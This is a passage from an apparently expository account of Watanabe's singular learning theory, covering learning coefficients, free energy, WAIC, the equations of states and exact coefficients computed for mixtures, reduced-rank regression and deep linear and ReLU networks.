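The factor in braces is at least 1 and bounded, so it does not affect λ. The volume factor is the absolute value of the determinant of the derivatives of the old variables with respect to the new ones, and it equals |r · s³ · v|.

| New variable | Power in K | Power in the volume factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| s | 6 | 3 | 2/3 |
| u | 0 | 0 | none |
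| v | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest ratio is 2/3 and only s attains it, so λ = 2/3 and m = 1.

A rough volume count also gives λ = 2/3. Suppose the input weights b and d are both about s in size, while the output weights have ordinary size. The linear parts of the two units cancel to within s³ if c lies within about s² of −ab/d, and K is then about s⁶. The available volume is about s for b, s for d and s² for c, or s⁴ in total, which is about K^(2/3). If the two units could not cancel, K would be a²b² + c²d². By a lemma in Watanabe's 2000 paper, the coefficients of separate groups of parameters add, so λ would be 1.

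With 1,000 observations, the term λ log n is 4.6 for the two-unit network, compared with a BIC penalty of 13.8. But each new model needs its own substitution. Watanabe wrote in 2000 that a complete resolution is generally not easy to find, but that a partial one still gives an upper bound on λ, because every pole it reveals is a pole of the zeta function. A mid-2000s project summary in KAKEN, the Japanese database of research grants, still describes the calculations as very difficult, partly because of singular points that are not isolated.

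### From free energy to generalization error

Since the average generalization error is F(n + 1) − F(n), it is tempting to take differences in the theorem and conclude that the error is λ/n. Watanabe was careful to claim less. If the error has an asymptotic expansion, he wrote, it must be

λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n) plus smaller terms.

The theorem bounds the remainder but does not prevent it from oscillating. A remainder of ½·sin(log n), for example, never exceeds ½, but its increase from n to n + 1 is about ½·cos(log n)/n, the same order as λ/n. For the two-unit network, n times the error would then oscillate indefinitely between about 0.17 and 1.17. Nothing suggests that real models behave this way, but the 1999 proof does not rule it out.

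The theorem establishes that the errors at sample sizes up to n add up to λ log n − (m − 1) log log n within a constant, so a model with a smaller λ accumulates less error in the long run. In his report for 2000, Watanabe listed a rigorous derivation of the error at a given sample size among the tasks for the next year, and he supplied one after 2001.

The correction term in his formula is not negligible when m is above 1. For the single unit a·tanh(bx) at the zero function, λ/n is 1/(2n) and the correction is −1/(n log n). The correction lowers the predicted error by 29% at 1,000 observations and by 14% at a million.

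### True distributions outside the model

The theorem covers only true functions that the model can reproduce exactly. Watanabe extended the analysis in the 2000 paper, for networks with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, in which each hidden unit also has a bias weight. He began with true functions that k of the H units can reproduce. A partial resolution gives

λ ≤ λ(k) = ½ [k(M + N + 1) + (H − k) · min(M + 1, N)].

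Each hidden unit needed to represent the true function contributes half the number of its weights to the bound, as in a regular model. A superfluous unit contributes less, because its effect can be removed by setting either its N output weights or its M + 1 input weights to zero, and the bound uses whichever number is smaller. With ten inputs, one output and 20 hidden units, of which the true function needs five, the network has 240 weights. A regular model of that size has λ = 120. The bound here is 37.5, and each superfluous unit adds at most 1/2 although it has 12 weights.

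If no setting of the weights reproduces the true function, let E(k) be the average squared error of the best approximation with k units, and σ² the variance of the noise. The free energy then satisfies

F(n) ≤ min over k of [n·E(k)/σ² + λ(k) log n] + bounded terms.

Assuming again that an expansion exists, Watanabe extended this to the generalization error, with the bound E(k)/σ² + λ(k)/n. Its minimum over k shows how the Bayesian predictor adapts to the amount of data. In the example, using one more unit raises λ(k) by 5.5. If that unit would lower E(k)/σ² by 0.01, using it lowers the bound only above 550 observations. Watanabe described this process as selecting a suitable singularity as the data accumulate. A large network first behaves like a small one, then uses more of its units when there is enough data to justify them.

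These results are weaker than the theorem for true distributions inside the model because they are only upper bounds, and a bound on the total free energy does not strictly limit the error at a particular n. The advantage over a regular model also disappears as n grows if every additional unit improves the approximation, because the minimum eventually falls at k = H, where λ(H) = d/2. The theory thus supports large singular models mainly when there are few data relative to the model's size, which Watanabe considered the usual situation for neural networks.

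### Jeffreys' prior

All these advantages depend on a prior that is positive at the singularities, and Jeffreys' prior is zero there. Statisticians often choose Jeffreys' prior when they want a rule that does not depend on how they parametrize the model, but it is awkward to use with networks. *Jeffreys' prior for layered neural networks*, an earlier conference paper, had approximated it numerically because it was hard to write as a simple function of the weights.

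The network a·tanh(bx) is an example of how the prior removes the advantage. As b shrinks, the derivatives of the output with respect to a and b become almost proportional to each other, and the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is approximately a constant times a²b⁶. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so it behaves like |a|·|b|³ near the origin. These powers multiply the volume factor in the zeta function, which raises the ratio for a from 1/2 to (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the ratio for b from 1/2 to (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The smallest ratio is 1 and only a attains it, so λ = 1 and m = 1, the values of a regular model with two parameters.

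Watanabe proved that, in general, λ is at least d/2 under Jeffreys' prior, and that m = 1 if λ equals d/2. This prior does not depend on the choice of coordinates, so he could work throughout in the coordinates that Hironaka's theorem supplies. For the networks with M inputs and N outputs, he found that λ = d/2 and m = 1 even if the true function needs only some of the units. The free energy of such a network then has the form of BIC, although Schwarz's argument does not apply to it.

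Watanabe concluded that the prior should depend on the purpose. In the example with 20 units, λ is 120 under Jeffreys' prior and at most 37.5 under a positive prior, so with Jeffreys' prior the network needs at least 3.2 times as many observations for the same accuracy, if the λ/n law holds. The higher coefficient may help in finding the right number of units, because it penalizes extra units more heavily. The network with exactly five units has λ = 30 when its best parameters are regular. Fifteen extra units add 90 log n to the free energy under Jeffreys' prior, or about 620 at 1,000 observations, but at most 7.5 log n, or about 52, under a positive prior. Watanabe claimed only that Jeffreys' prior "may enable" statisticians to find the true model with higher probability. He had not yet tested this, but for 2001 he planned simulations to compare the choice of model with the accuracy of prediction.

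## Later proofs, 2001 to 2018

By 2001 Watanabe had proved how the free energy grows, but he had not proved that the generalization error at a given sample size is λ/n, and he had only upper bounds for true distributions outside the model. He nevertheless concluded in his 2000 NeurIPS paper that a singular model with a positive prior predicts better than a regular one even when the truth lies outside the model. He soon found that closeness to a singularity can also do slight harm.

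### True functions close to a singularity

Watanabe and Amari studied the model y = a·(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N·e_N(x)) + noise, where the functions eⱼ are fixed and uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1. The output depends only on the N products abⱼ. Fitting these products directly as N ordinary coefficients gives a regular model with a generalization error of N/(2n). Comparing the two models isolates the effect of the singularities at a = 0 and b = 0. As before, the true function lies at distance c/n from the zero function, which is about the smallest distance that n observations can detect.

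At c = 0 the error is 1/(2n), whatever the value of N. As c grows, the error approaches N/(2n), and for small N it overshoots:

- with N = 2, the singular version has the larger error for every c above about 3.9;
- with N = 3, it has the larger error for c between about 7 and 23;
- with N = 4, 5 or 6, it has the smaller error for every c.

These results come from numerical integration. An expansion for large c gives an error of [N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/(2c)]/(2n), so the correction changes sign at N = 3. For a fixed true function, singularities do not raise the Bayesian error to leading order, but they can when the true function is barely detectable. Based on the other cases, Watanabe and Amari suggested that a Bayesian with at least four coefficients to estimate can expect better predictions after adding the redundant factor a.

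Their second result concerned the training error, the average of log q(Xᵢ) − log p(Xᵢ|data) over the observations used to fit the model. Akaike's correction relies on the average training and generalization errors being equal and opposite, which is true in a regular model but not near a singularity. With N = 2 and a true function of zero, the formulas give a generalization error of 0.5/n and a training error of about −0.90/n. The gap is 1.4/n, whereas Akaike's correction would be 3/n for the three weights or 2/n for the two products. The gap also changes with c, which the statistician does not know. Watanabe and Amari concluded that the conventional method cannot estimate generalization error from training error, and they left the problem for future study.

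### The standard form

To solve it, Watanabe needed the limiting shape of the posterior, but the 1999 proof had only bounded the noise. Let f(x, w) be the log loss of parameter w on an observation x, minus the log loss of the best parameter. Its average over the true distribution is K(w). The 1999 proof divided the noise by the square root of K(w). This ratio is 0/0 at the best parameters, so it has no well-defined limit there in the original coordinates.

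Hironaka's change of variables w = g(u) removes the difficulty. In the new coordinates K equals u^(2k), shorthand for a product of even powers of the variables. Under a condition discussed below, f is divisible by u^k, the square root of K, so that f(x, g(u)) = a(x, u)·u^k for some analytic function a(x, u). The total excess loss on the sample then takes what Watanabe calls the standard form:

n·Kₙ(g(u)) = n·u^(2k) − √n·u^k·ξₙ(u)

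Here ξₙ(u) is the sum of u^k − a(Xᵢ, u) over the observations, divided by √n. Every term has mean zero, so by a version of the central limit theorem for random functions, ξₙ approaches a Gaussian process ξ as n grows. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

For the network a·tanh(bx), when the true function is zero, u^k near the origin is the product ab from the 1999 proof, up to a constant. At the origin, ξ is a single normal variable that measures the chance correlation between x and y in the sample. Along the line a = 0, ξ varies with b because each function tanh(bx) matches the noise to a different degree.

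Substituting t = n·u^(2k) turns the exponent of the posterior into −t + √t·ξₙ(u). The sample size then appears only in a factor (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ in front, and what remains is a distribution over t and u with density proportional to

t^(λ−1) · exp(−t + √t·ξₙ(u)).

Watanabe calls this the renormalized posterior. It implies that the bounded remainder in the free energy formula converges to a random variable and that its average converges to a constant, whereas the 1999 theorem allowed the average to oscillate forever. Watanabe could also calculate the errors from the renormalized posterior without taking differences of the free energy.

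### Four errors and the equations of states

Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) compared two ways of predicting. Bayes prediction averages p(x|w) over the posterior, while Gibbs prediction uses a single parameter drawn from the posterior. Each has an error on the training data and an error on new data, which gives four errors in all.

The Gibbs error on new data is the posterior average of K, so n times this error is the average of t under the renormalized posterior. Integration by parts over t gives

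average of t = λ + ½ · (average of √t·ξ).

A second integration by parts, over the Gaussian process, shows that the average of √t·ξ over data sets equals the limiting average of the functional variance V, the sum over the observations of the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w). Half of this limit is the singular fluctuation ν, the second number of the theory, so n times the Gibbs error on new data tends to λ + ν. On the training data the excess loss is t − √t·ξ, and subtracting the average of √t·ξ, which is 2ν, gives λ − ν. Averaging predictions over the posterior lowers the loss by half the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, which subtracts another ν from both limits.

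| Average error, multiplied by n | Formula | Regular model, two parameters | a·(b₁e₁ + b₂e₂), true function zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, new data | λ | 1 | 0.50 |
| Bayes, training data | λ − 2ν | −1 | −0.90 |
| Gibbs, new data | λ + ν | 2 | 1.20 |
| Gibbs, training data | λ − ν | 0 | −0.20 |

The regular model has λ = ν = 1, and the singular one has λ = 0.5 and ν ≈ 0.70. The first row is the law that Watanabe conjectured in 1999, now proved without any assumption about an expansion.

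In both columns the gap between new data and training data is the same for Bayes as for Gibbs, and it is twice the difference between the two training errors. Watanabe named these relations the equations of states:

(Bayes, new) − (Bayes, training) = 2 · [(Gibbs, training) − (Bayes, training)]

(Gibbs, new) − (Gibbs, training) = 2 · [(Gibbs, training) − (Bayes, training)]

The equations hold for averages over data sets, up to terms smaller than 1/n. If the posterior has an inverse temperature β other than 1, the factor 2 becomes 2β. Because the learning coefficient cancels, a statistician can use the equations without knowing λ or ν, but they also give no information about the singularities.

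The temperature also affects the Bayes error of singular models, but not of regular ones that contain the truth. In general, n times the Bayes error on new data tends to (λ − ν)/β + ν. When a regular model contains the truth, λ and ν both equal d/2, so β drops out. In a singular model, λ and ν usually differ, and ν itself depends on β. The limit depends on λ alone only when β = 1, which gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

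Watanabe's theorem has conditions, although he wrote that the equations hold for any true distribution, any model and any prior. Some parameter must reproduce the true distribution, the parameters must lie in a closed and bounded set, and f must be analytic in w with finite sixth moments. The prior must be a smooth positive function multiplied by an analytic one. Watanabe gave an example in which a smooth prior is not enough, with a prior proportional to exp(−1/w²) near the best parameter w = 0. This prior is infinitely differentiable, but it approaches zero faster than any power of w as w approaches 0. If K = w², the average free energy without noise grows like 2√n, and the error falls like 1/√n instead of 1/n.

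Some models satisfy the conditions after a change of parameters. A mixture of two fixed distributions with weights a and 1 − a is not analytic at a = 0. It becomes analytic if the weights are written as α² and β², with α² + β² = 1.

### The derivation of WAIC

The equations of states lead directly to a criterion for comparing models. The average Bayes error on new data exceeds the training error by 2ν/n, and 2ν is the limiting average of V, which a statistician can calculate from posterior samples. The unknown entropy of q enters both errors in the same way, so it cancels when they are replaced by ordinary log losses. The criterion is

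WAIC = (training loss of the Bayesian predictor) + V/n.

The 2007 paper proposed a version that used twice the difference between the Gibbs and Bayes training losses instead of V/n. The two versions have the same average up to terms smaller than 1/n. The form with V appears in Watanabe's 2010 journal article, *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, which established WAIC's relation to cross-validation and focused on how the criterion behaves on individual data sets.

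V takes the place of the parameter count. In a regular model that contains the truth, V approaches d and WAIC agrees with Akaike's criterion. If the model is regular but does not contain the truth, 2ν is the trace of I·J⁻¹, the correction in Takeuchi's criterion. Here J is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the best parameter, and I is the matrix of average products of first derivatives. Watanabe proved the equations for such models in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) and noted the agreement with Takeuchi's criterion. In the example with two products, the average of V is about 1.4. Watanabe could not derive a general value of ν for singular models. In 2010 he described λ as known for several of them and ν as unknown, but WAIC needs only the estimate of ν.

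In leave-one-out cross-validation, a statistician predicts each observation from the posterior based on all the others. Removing an observation from a posterior amounts to dividing by its likelihood, so the predicted probability of Xᵢ is 1 divided by the posterior average of 1/p(Xᵢ|w). Both criteria can then be read off a single function:

T(α) = (1/n) · Σ log (posterior average of p(Xᵢ|w)^α)

The training loss is −T(1), the cross-validation loss is T(−1), and V/n is the second derivative of T at zero. WAIC is therefore −T(1) + T″(0). In a Taylor expansion around zero, WAIC and the cross-validation loss agree through the third derivative and differ by one-twelfth of the fourth. That derivative is of order 1/n², much smaller than the λ/n that the criteria are meant to detect. The expansion assumes the observations are independent. If the inputs of a regression are fixed or depend on one another,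 WAIC still estimates the loss at those inputs, but cross-validation does not.

Watanabe also proved a limitation of both criteria. The Bayes generalization error and the cross-validation error, each measured relative to the best parameter, add up to 2λ/n on every large data set, apart from smaller terms. The same holds with WAIC. Because the sum is constant, a sample that makes a model's WAIC lower than usual makes its true loss higher than usual by the same amount, even though WAIC is right on average. In his 2022 review, Watanabe called this a disadvantage of the two criteria and pointed to adjusted versions with a smaller variance.

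### The finite-variance condition

Dividing f by u^k is possible only if f is small wherever K is small. Watanabe's condition is that, for some constant c, every parameter near the best ones satisfies

average of f(X, w)² ≤ c · K(w).

The square of f is then divisible by u^(2k), and f is divisible by u^k. Because K is the mean of f, the condition bounds the variance of the log loss ratio by a fixed multiple of its mean.

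The condition always holds if the model contains the truth. Since p(x|w) integrates to 1, K(w) is then also the average of f + exp(−f) − 1, which for small f is at least a constant times f². The condition also holds if the model is regular, because both sides are approximately quadratic near the single best parameter. By 2009 Watanabe had covered these two cases, and he concluded in the abstract of that year's paper that the equations were "always applicable without any condition on the unknown true distribution". The remaining case, a singular model that does not contain the truth, is probably the usual one for a neural network trained on real data.

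Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, studied this combination. He called a problem renormalizable if moving from the best distribution p₀ to another distribution in the model raises the expected loss by at least a fixed fraction of the divergence between the two. Under that condition he derived the same four formulas in λ and ν. The name comes from physics, where researchers sometimes call a system renormalizable if a change of scale reveals a universal law. His later papers replace this condition with the inequality above, under the name "relatively finite variance".

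His counterexample has a single parameter, a. The data come from a standard normal distribution in the plane. The model is a normal distribution with the same covariance, centred at (a, √(1 − a² + a⁴)). The squared distance of this centre from the origin is 1 + a⁴, so the best parameter is a = 0 and K = a⁴/2. Near a = 0 the centre moves almost along the circle of radius 1. Models centred on this circle are all equally far from the true distribution, so the expected loss hardly changes, although the model itself changes roughly in proportion to a. The variance of f is about a², which is 2/a² times its mean, so no constant c bounds this ratio.

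The noise then pulls the posterior away from the best parameter. Its strength is about √n·a·ξ₁, where ξ₁ is a standard normal variable, and only n·a⁴/2 opposes it. The two balance when a is of order n^(−1/6), where both are of order n^(1/3). The free energy formula would give λ log n with λ = 1/4, but the average is about −0.49·n^(1/3) + ⅓ log n. Leaving out bounded terms, the formula gives +1.7 at 1,000 observations, whereas the average is about −2.6, and the difference grows without limit as n increases.

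The errors are also of a different order, n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n, and the Bayesian predictor is on average better than the best single parameter. The predictor averages normal distributions centred along an arc, so its centre lies slightly inside the arc, closer to the truth. V grows like n^(1/3), so ν does not exist as a finite limit.

The equations of states still hold in this example, to order n^(−2/3), so WAIC estimates the average loss correctly to that order. Watanabe's 2009 claim therefore holds up better here than the formulas in λ and ν. But one example does not prove the claim in general, and he wrote that the general case without the condition was still difficult. The condition depends on the unknown q, so nobody can check it directly on real data, and for a trained network it is an assumption.

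### Several best distributions

The formulas also assume that all the best parameters give the same distribution p₀. This always holds in realizable and regular cases, but a singular model that does not contain the true distribution may contain several distributions equally far from it. For example, suppose a model contains only two normal distributions of variance 1, with means −1 and 1, and the true mean is 0. Both have K = 0. Their log losses on an observation x differ by 2x, which has a variance of 4, so the finite-variance condition fails. In any one sample, random variation makes one of the two fit better, and the posterior concentrates on that one. This lowers the average free energy by about 0.80·√n, or 25 at 1,000 observations. Nagayasu and Watanabe analysed the free energy for such cases in a 2022 article, to which Watanabe refers readers of his review.

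If the candidates are only nearly tied, the standard results apply region by region. In his 2024 review Watanabe splits the prior into a finite number of pieces, each covering one region of parameter space. Piece k has its own lowest loss L(w_k) and its own learning coefficient λ_k. The total free energy differs from the smallest free energy of any piece by at most the logarithm of the number of pieces, so

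Fₙ = min over k of [n·L(w_k) + λ_k log n] + terms of order log log n.

In 2000 Watanabe had proved only an upper bound of this kind, for layered networks. Here it becomes an equality for general models, provided that each region meets the theory's conditions. As n grows, the region with the minimum can change, and the posterior then jumps from one part of parameter space to another, which Watanabe calls a phase transition.

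Suppose a simple region has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one and a learning coefficient 3 lower. Their free energies are equal when 0.01·n = 3 log n, at about 2,300 observations, and the posterior then moves to the complex region. Their expected prediction losses, L(w_k) + λ_k/n, are already equal at 300 observations. Between these two sample sizes, the posterior stays in the simple region although the complex one would predict better. The conflict between free energy and generalization error that Watanabe and Amari found near a singularity therefore also arises inside a single model.

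### The books of 2009, 2012 and 2018

Watanabe collected these results in three books. Cambridge University Press published *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* in 2009. The book's early chapters cover singularities, resolution, zeta functions and random processes on function spaces, and the learning theory follows in the sixth chapter. Watanabe's later papers cite it for the proofs in the realizable singular case, for worked examples of resolution, and for the extension of the standard form to maximum likelihood. It suits readers who want full proofs and are willing to learn the algebraic geometry needed to follow them.

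The second book, in Japanese, has a title that translates as *Theory and Methods of Bayesian Statistics*. Corona published it in 2012 at 200 pages, according to *Watanabe Sumio*, a publication list kept by Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The book was the forerunner of the 300-page *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*, which CRC Press published in 2018.

The 2018 book is written for statisticians. It begins with regular posteriors, then covers posteriors already in standard form, and uses resolution only for the general case. The finite-variance condition replaces realizability as the main assumption, so the formulas for free energy, generalization error and WAIC also cover models that do not contain the true distribution. The book also has chapters on posterior sampling and information criteria. Watanabe cites it on practical questions, such as how WAIC and cross-validation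 diverge when a sample contains a highly influential observation, and how the prior on a mixture's weights can move the posterior from one phase to another.

Daniel Filan lists the 2009 and 2018 books as the reference textbooks, under the nicknames "the grey book" and "the green book", in his entry on the theory at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

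## Learning coefficients calculated for particular models

Watanabe's theorem gives a model's learning coefficient only after someone resolves the singularities of its loss, and researchers have done this for only a few models. Watanabe's 2024 review lists results for about a dozen kinds of model, but for several of them the articles it cites give only upper bounds.

### Upper bounds for models with hidden parts

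An upper bound is easier to get than an exact value because one may replace the excess loss K with a larger and simpler function. The larger function is small on a smaller set of parameters, so its learning coefficient is at least λ. One simple bound needs no blow-up. If K is zero whenever d₁ of the parameters take certain values, whatever the others are, then λ is at most d₁/2.

A mixture model puts weight α on a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and weight 1 − α on one with mean μ₂, both with variance 1. If the true distribution is the standard normal, the model matches it whenever α = 0 and μ₂ = 0, whatever the value of μ₁. The learning coefficient λ is therefore at most 1, compared with 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

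Keisuke Yamazaki and Watanabe published upper bounds for mixture models in 2003. In 2005 they analyzed Boltzmann machines (networks of randomly switching binary units) and hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and influences each observation. They also bounded the free energy of Bayesian networks with hidden variables in *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks*, posted online in 2012. Their proof splits the problem into two parts. The first behaves like a model whose parameters the data can determine, so the classical formula bounds it. The second contains the superfluous hidden states and all the singularities, and is the only part that needs algebraic geometry.

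Such bounds are enough to show an advantage over regular models. They are less useful for choosing between two singular models, because the model with the smaller bound may have the larger exact coefficient.

### The exact answer for reduced-rank regression

In 2005 Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe calculated λ and m exactly for reduced-rank regression, a family of models that predict N outputs from M inputs with a matrix of limited rank. Such a model is the same as a neural network with H hidden units that apply no nonlinear function. The network multiplies its inputs by the matrix BA, where A contains the weights from inputs to hidden units and B contains the weights from hidden units to outputs.

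The formula is shortest as a special case of one for linear networks of any depth, which Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates. Let r be the rank of the true matrix, and let p = M − r, q = N − r and h = H − r. If none of p, q and h exceeds the sum of the other two, then

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + [(p + q + h)² − 2(p² + q² + h²)]/8,

with m = 1. If p + q + h is odd, λ is larger by 1/8 and m = 2. If one of the three does exceed the sum of the others, the second term becomes half the product of the two smaller ones, and m = 1.

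For a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and a true matrix of zero, p, q and h are all 2, and the formula gives λ = (36 − 24)/8 = 3/2. A regular model with the same number of weights, eight, would have λ = 4.

Counting dimensions confirms this value. K lies between two positive multiples of the sum of the squared entries of BA, so the best parameters are the pairs of matrices with BA = 0. They include two kinds of smooth region:

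- If A = 0 and B is invertible, B has four free entries. The loss rises quadratically in the other four directions, which gives 4/2 = 2. The case B = 0 is the same.
- If A and B both have rank 1, A has three degrees of freedom. B must send the single direction that A produces to zero, which leaves it two. The loss therefore stays at zero in five directions and rises in three, which gives 3/2.

The smallest value determines λ, so λ is at most 3/2. The dimension count does not cover the points where these regions meet, such as the origin. Near the origin, shrinking all eight weights by a factor s multiplies K by s⁴ and the volume by s⁸, which gives a ratio of 8/4 = 2, higher than 3/2. Showing that no other way of approaching such points gives a ratio below 3/2 takes a full resolution of singularities, which Aoyagi and Watanabe supplied.

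This network can represent any 2 × 2 matrix, as can an ordinary regression with four coefficients, which has λ = 2. When the true matrix is zero, writing the model as a product lowers the Bayesian error by a quarter. When the true matrix has rank 1 or 2, λ is 2 for the product as well, so this advantage disappears. At rank 1 the multiplicity is 2, which still lowers the free energy slightly.

Once h exceeds p + q, the formula reduces to MN/2, so adding more hidden units no longer changes λ. The value can also reach MN/2 at smaller h. For example, *Learning under Singularity* (2024) gives λ = 6 for three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and a true matrix of rank 3. This is half the number of entries in the 12-entry matrix that the network computes, although the network has 21 weights.

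*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013), by Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer, notes that λ and m depend on the true matrix only through its rank. This makes the formula convenient, but a statistician trying to find the rank must already know it to calculate the penalty. Researchers also use reduced-rank regression to test other methods, because its values are exact. For example, *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) compares its upper bounds with these exact values.

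### Ideals, repeated blow-ups and Newton diagrams

*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) credits Aoyagi with publishing, in 2010, the exact value λ = 3/4 for the mixture of two normal distributions. A reader can follow the calculation by hand, and it uses the main techniques of the field.

The first step replaces K with a polynomial. Expanding the mixture density in powers of the two means produces the sums

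S_k = αμ₁^k + (1 − α)μ₂^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The density equals the standard normal only if all these sums are zero, and near such parameters K behaves like a weighted sum of their squares. The first two sums are enough, because every later sum follows from the two before it, as in S₃ = (μ₁ + μ₂)S₂ − μ₁μ₂S₁. The ideal generated by a list of functions is the set of all functions made by multiplying them by analytic functions and adding the results. If two lists generate the same ideal, their sums of squares have the same λ and m. The mixture therefore has the same learning coefficient as S₁² + S₂².

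For a weight α strictly between 0 and 1, take u = S₁ as a new coordinate in place of μ₂ and write v for μ₁. When u = 0, S₂ is a constant times v². The polynomial then simplifies to u² + v⁴, which needs two blow-ups:

1. Setting u = vu′ gives v²(u′² + v²), with volume factor v. The expression in brackets is still zero at u′ = v = 0, so the singularity remains.
2. Setting u′ = vu″ gives v⁴(u″² + 1), with volume factor v². The brackets no longer vanish, and v contributes (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4.

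The other patches give 1 or 3/4, so λ = 3/4 for this region. The simple bound of 1 for this mixture, obtained by setting α = 0 and μ₂ = 0, was therefore too high. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) uses the same pair of blow-ups for a mixture of two binomial distributions, each counting successes in two trials, and also obtains 3/4.

Yamazaki, Aoyagi and Watanabe applied a quicker method, the Newton diagram, to learning theory in 2010. Each term of the polynomial becomes a point whose coordinates are its exponents, so u² + v⁴ gives the points (2, 0) and (0, 4). The diagram is the region on or beyond the line joining them. The diagonal from the origin, where both coordinates are equal, enters this region at (4/3, 4/3), and the learning coefficient is the reciprocal of that coordinate, 3/4. For a²b² the only point is (2, 2), so the coefficient is 1/2.

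The method is exact only if the terms on the edge of the diagram cannot cancel one another away from the coordinate axes. In the network a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), with zero as the true function, the terms can cancel because ab + cd vanishes for many nonzero weights, and the diagram gives 1 instead of the exact 2/3. A change of coordinates sometimes removes the cancellation, as the choice of u did for the mixture. Aoyagi gives this degeneracy as one reason learning models are hard to treat. No cancellation is possible when the ideal is generated by single products of powers, and *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) uses such diagrams to calculate its coefficients.

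### Mixtures and networks with one hidden layer

Normal mixtures and tanh networks lead to the same algebra. In the network, the output weights aᵢ replace the mixture's proportions and the input weights bᵢ replace the means, and the sums are Σaᵢbᵢ, Σaᵢbᵢ³ and so on through the odd powers. Aoyagi calls these Vandermonde matrix-type singularities, after the Vandermonde matrix, whose rows consist of successive powers. She has published on them since the mid-2000s and describes her results as exact values in some cases and bounds in others.

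Extending the earlier volume count from two hidden units to H units shows how slowly the coefficient grows. Suppose that all input weights are about s in size and that the output weights make the first j sums cancel to within s^(2j+1). The available volume is about s^(H + j² + j), and K is about s^(4j+2), so for every j

λ ≤ (H + j² + j)/(4j + 2).

With H = 2 and j = 1 this is 2/3, which is the exact value. With 100 units and j = 10 it is 5, while half the number of weights is 100. All of these figures are for the case where the true function is zero, so every unit is superfluous.

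### Matrix factorization with non-negative entries

Cancellation between units lowers λ, so models in which units cannot cancel should have higher learning coefficients. One such model is non-negative matrix factorization, which writes a data matrix as a product of two matrices with no negative entries. Naoki Hayashi and Watanabe published an upper bound for its learning coefficient in 2017.

In the 2-2-2 network with a true matrix of zero, if A and B are restricted to non-negative entries, BA = 0 only when every product in it is zero. K then behaves like a sum over the hidden units of the squared size of each unit's input weights times the squared size of its output weights. Each of these two factors has λ = 1. For functions of separate variables, the coefficient of a product is the smaller of the two coefficients, and the coefficient of a sum is their sum. Each unit therefore contributes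 1, and the total is 2, compared with 3/2 without the restriction.

In 2021 Hayashi published the exact learning coefficient of latent Dirichlet allocation, a widely used model that describes each document as a mixture of topics. The model is also a form of matrix factorization in which the entries of both matrices must be probabilities.

### Deep linear networks and ReLU networks

Aoyagi extended the 2005 formula to linear networks with any number of layers in 2024. For a network of L square weight matrices of width h, with a true matrix of zero, her formula simplifies to

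λ = [(L + 1)h² + a(L − a)]/(4L),

where a is the remainder when h is divided by L. If the true matrix has full rank, λ is h²/2 at every depth. For width 10 the values are:

| Weight matrices | Half the number of weights | λ, true matrix zero | λ, true matrix of rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 27.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 27.5 | 50 |

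In the table, adding layers lowers λ only if the true matrix has less than full rank, and for a zero matrix λ stops falling when the number of matrices reaches the width. Aoyagi concludes more broadly that λ decreases as layers are added, and calls this one theoretical reason why deep linear networks work well. The extra layers do not enlarge the set of functions the network can compute. Their benefit comes from averaging over a posterior in which simple functions occupy more volume.

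Adding bias weights to every layer raises λ by only half the number of outputs, because the earlier layers' biases have the same effect as the last layer's.

Aoyagi's 2025 paper also treats networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which Watanabe's 1999 theorem does not cover because they have a corner at zero. She divides the input space into regions in which the same units are active. The network is linear within each region, so she can apply the formula for linear networks to groups of hidden units and add the results. Units that are inactive for all inputs drop out of the calculation. She extends the analysis to the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Adding a constant to all outputs does not change these probabilities, so only the differences between outputs enter the ideal.

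In 2024, Shuya Nagayasu and Watanabe bounded the free energy of deep convolutional ReLU networks with and without connections that skip layers. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image.

### Formulas that cover many models

Yuki Kurumadani of Osaka University has looked for rules that apply to many models at once. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) defines a class one step removed from regular models. Suppose that r of the d parameters change the log loss to first order and that the others, after a suitable change of coordinates, change it only at order k. If these effects are linearly independent and the effects of order k cannot cancel, K behaves like r squares plus powers of order 2k, and

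λ = r/2 + (d − r)/(2k).

The polynomial u² + v⁴ has r = 1, d = 2 and k = 2, which gives 3/4.

His second paper applies this rule when the remaining parameters have no effect, so one can treat them as constants. This is always possible where the set of best parameters is smooth, as it is at most of its points. For the two-unit tanh network, typical points with b = d = 0 give 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, without the elaborate substitution that Watanabe used in 1999. But λ is the minimum over all best parameters, including those where the set is not smooth, so the rule alone gives only an upper bound. For K = (y² − x³)², every smooth point of the curve gives 1/2, but the cusp at the origin gives 5/12. Kurumadani checked one case of reduced-rank regression, and his value agreed with the 2005 formula.

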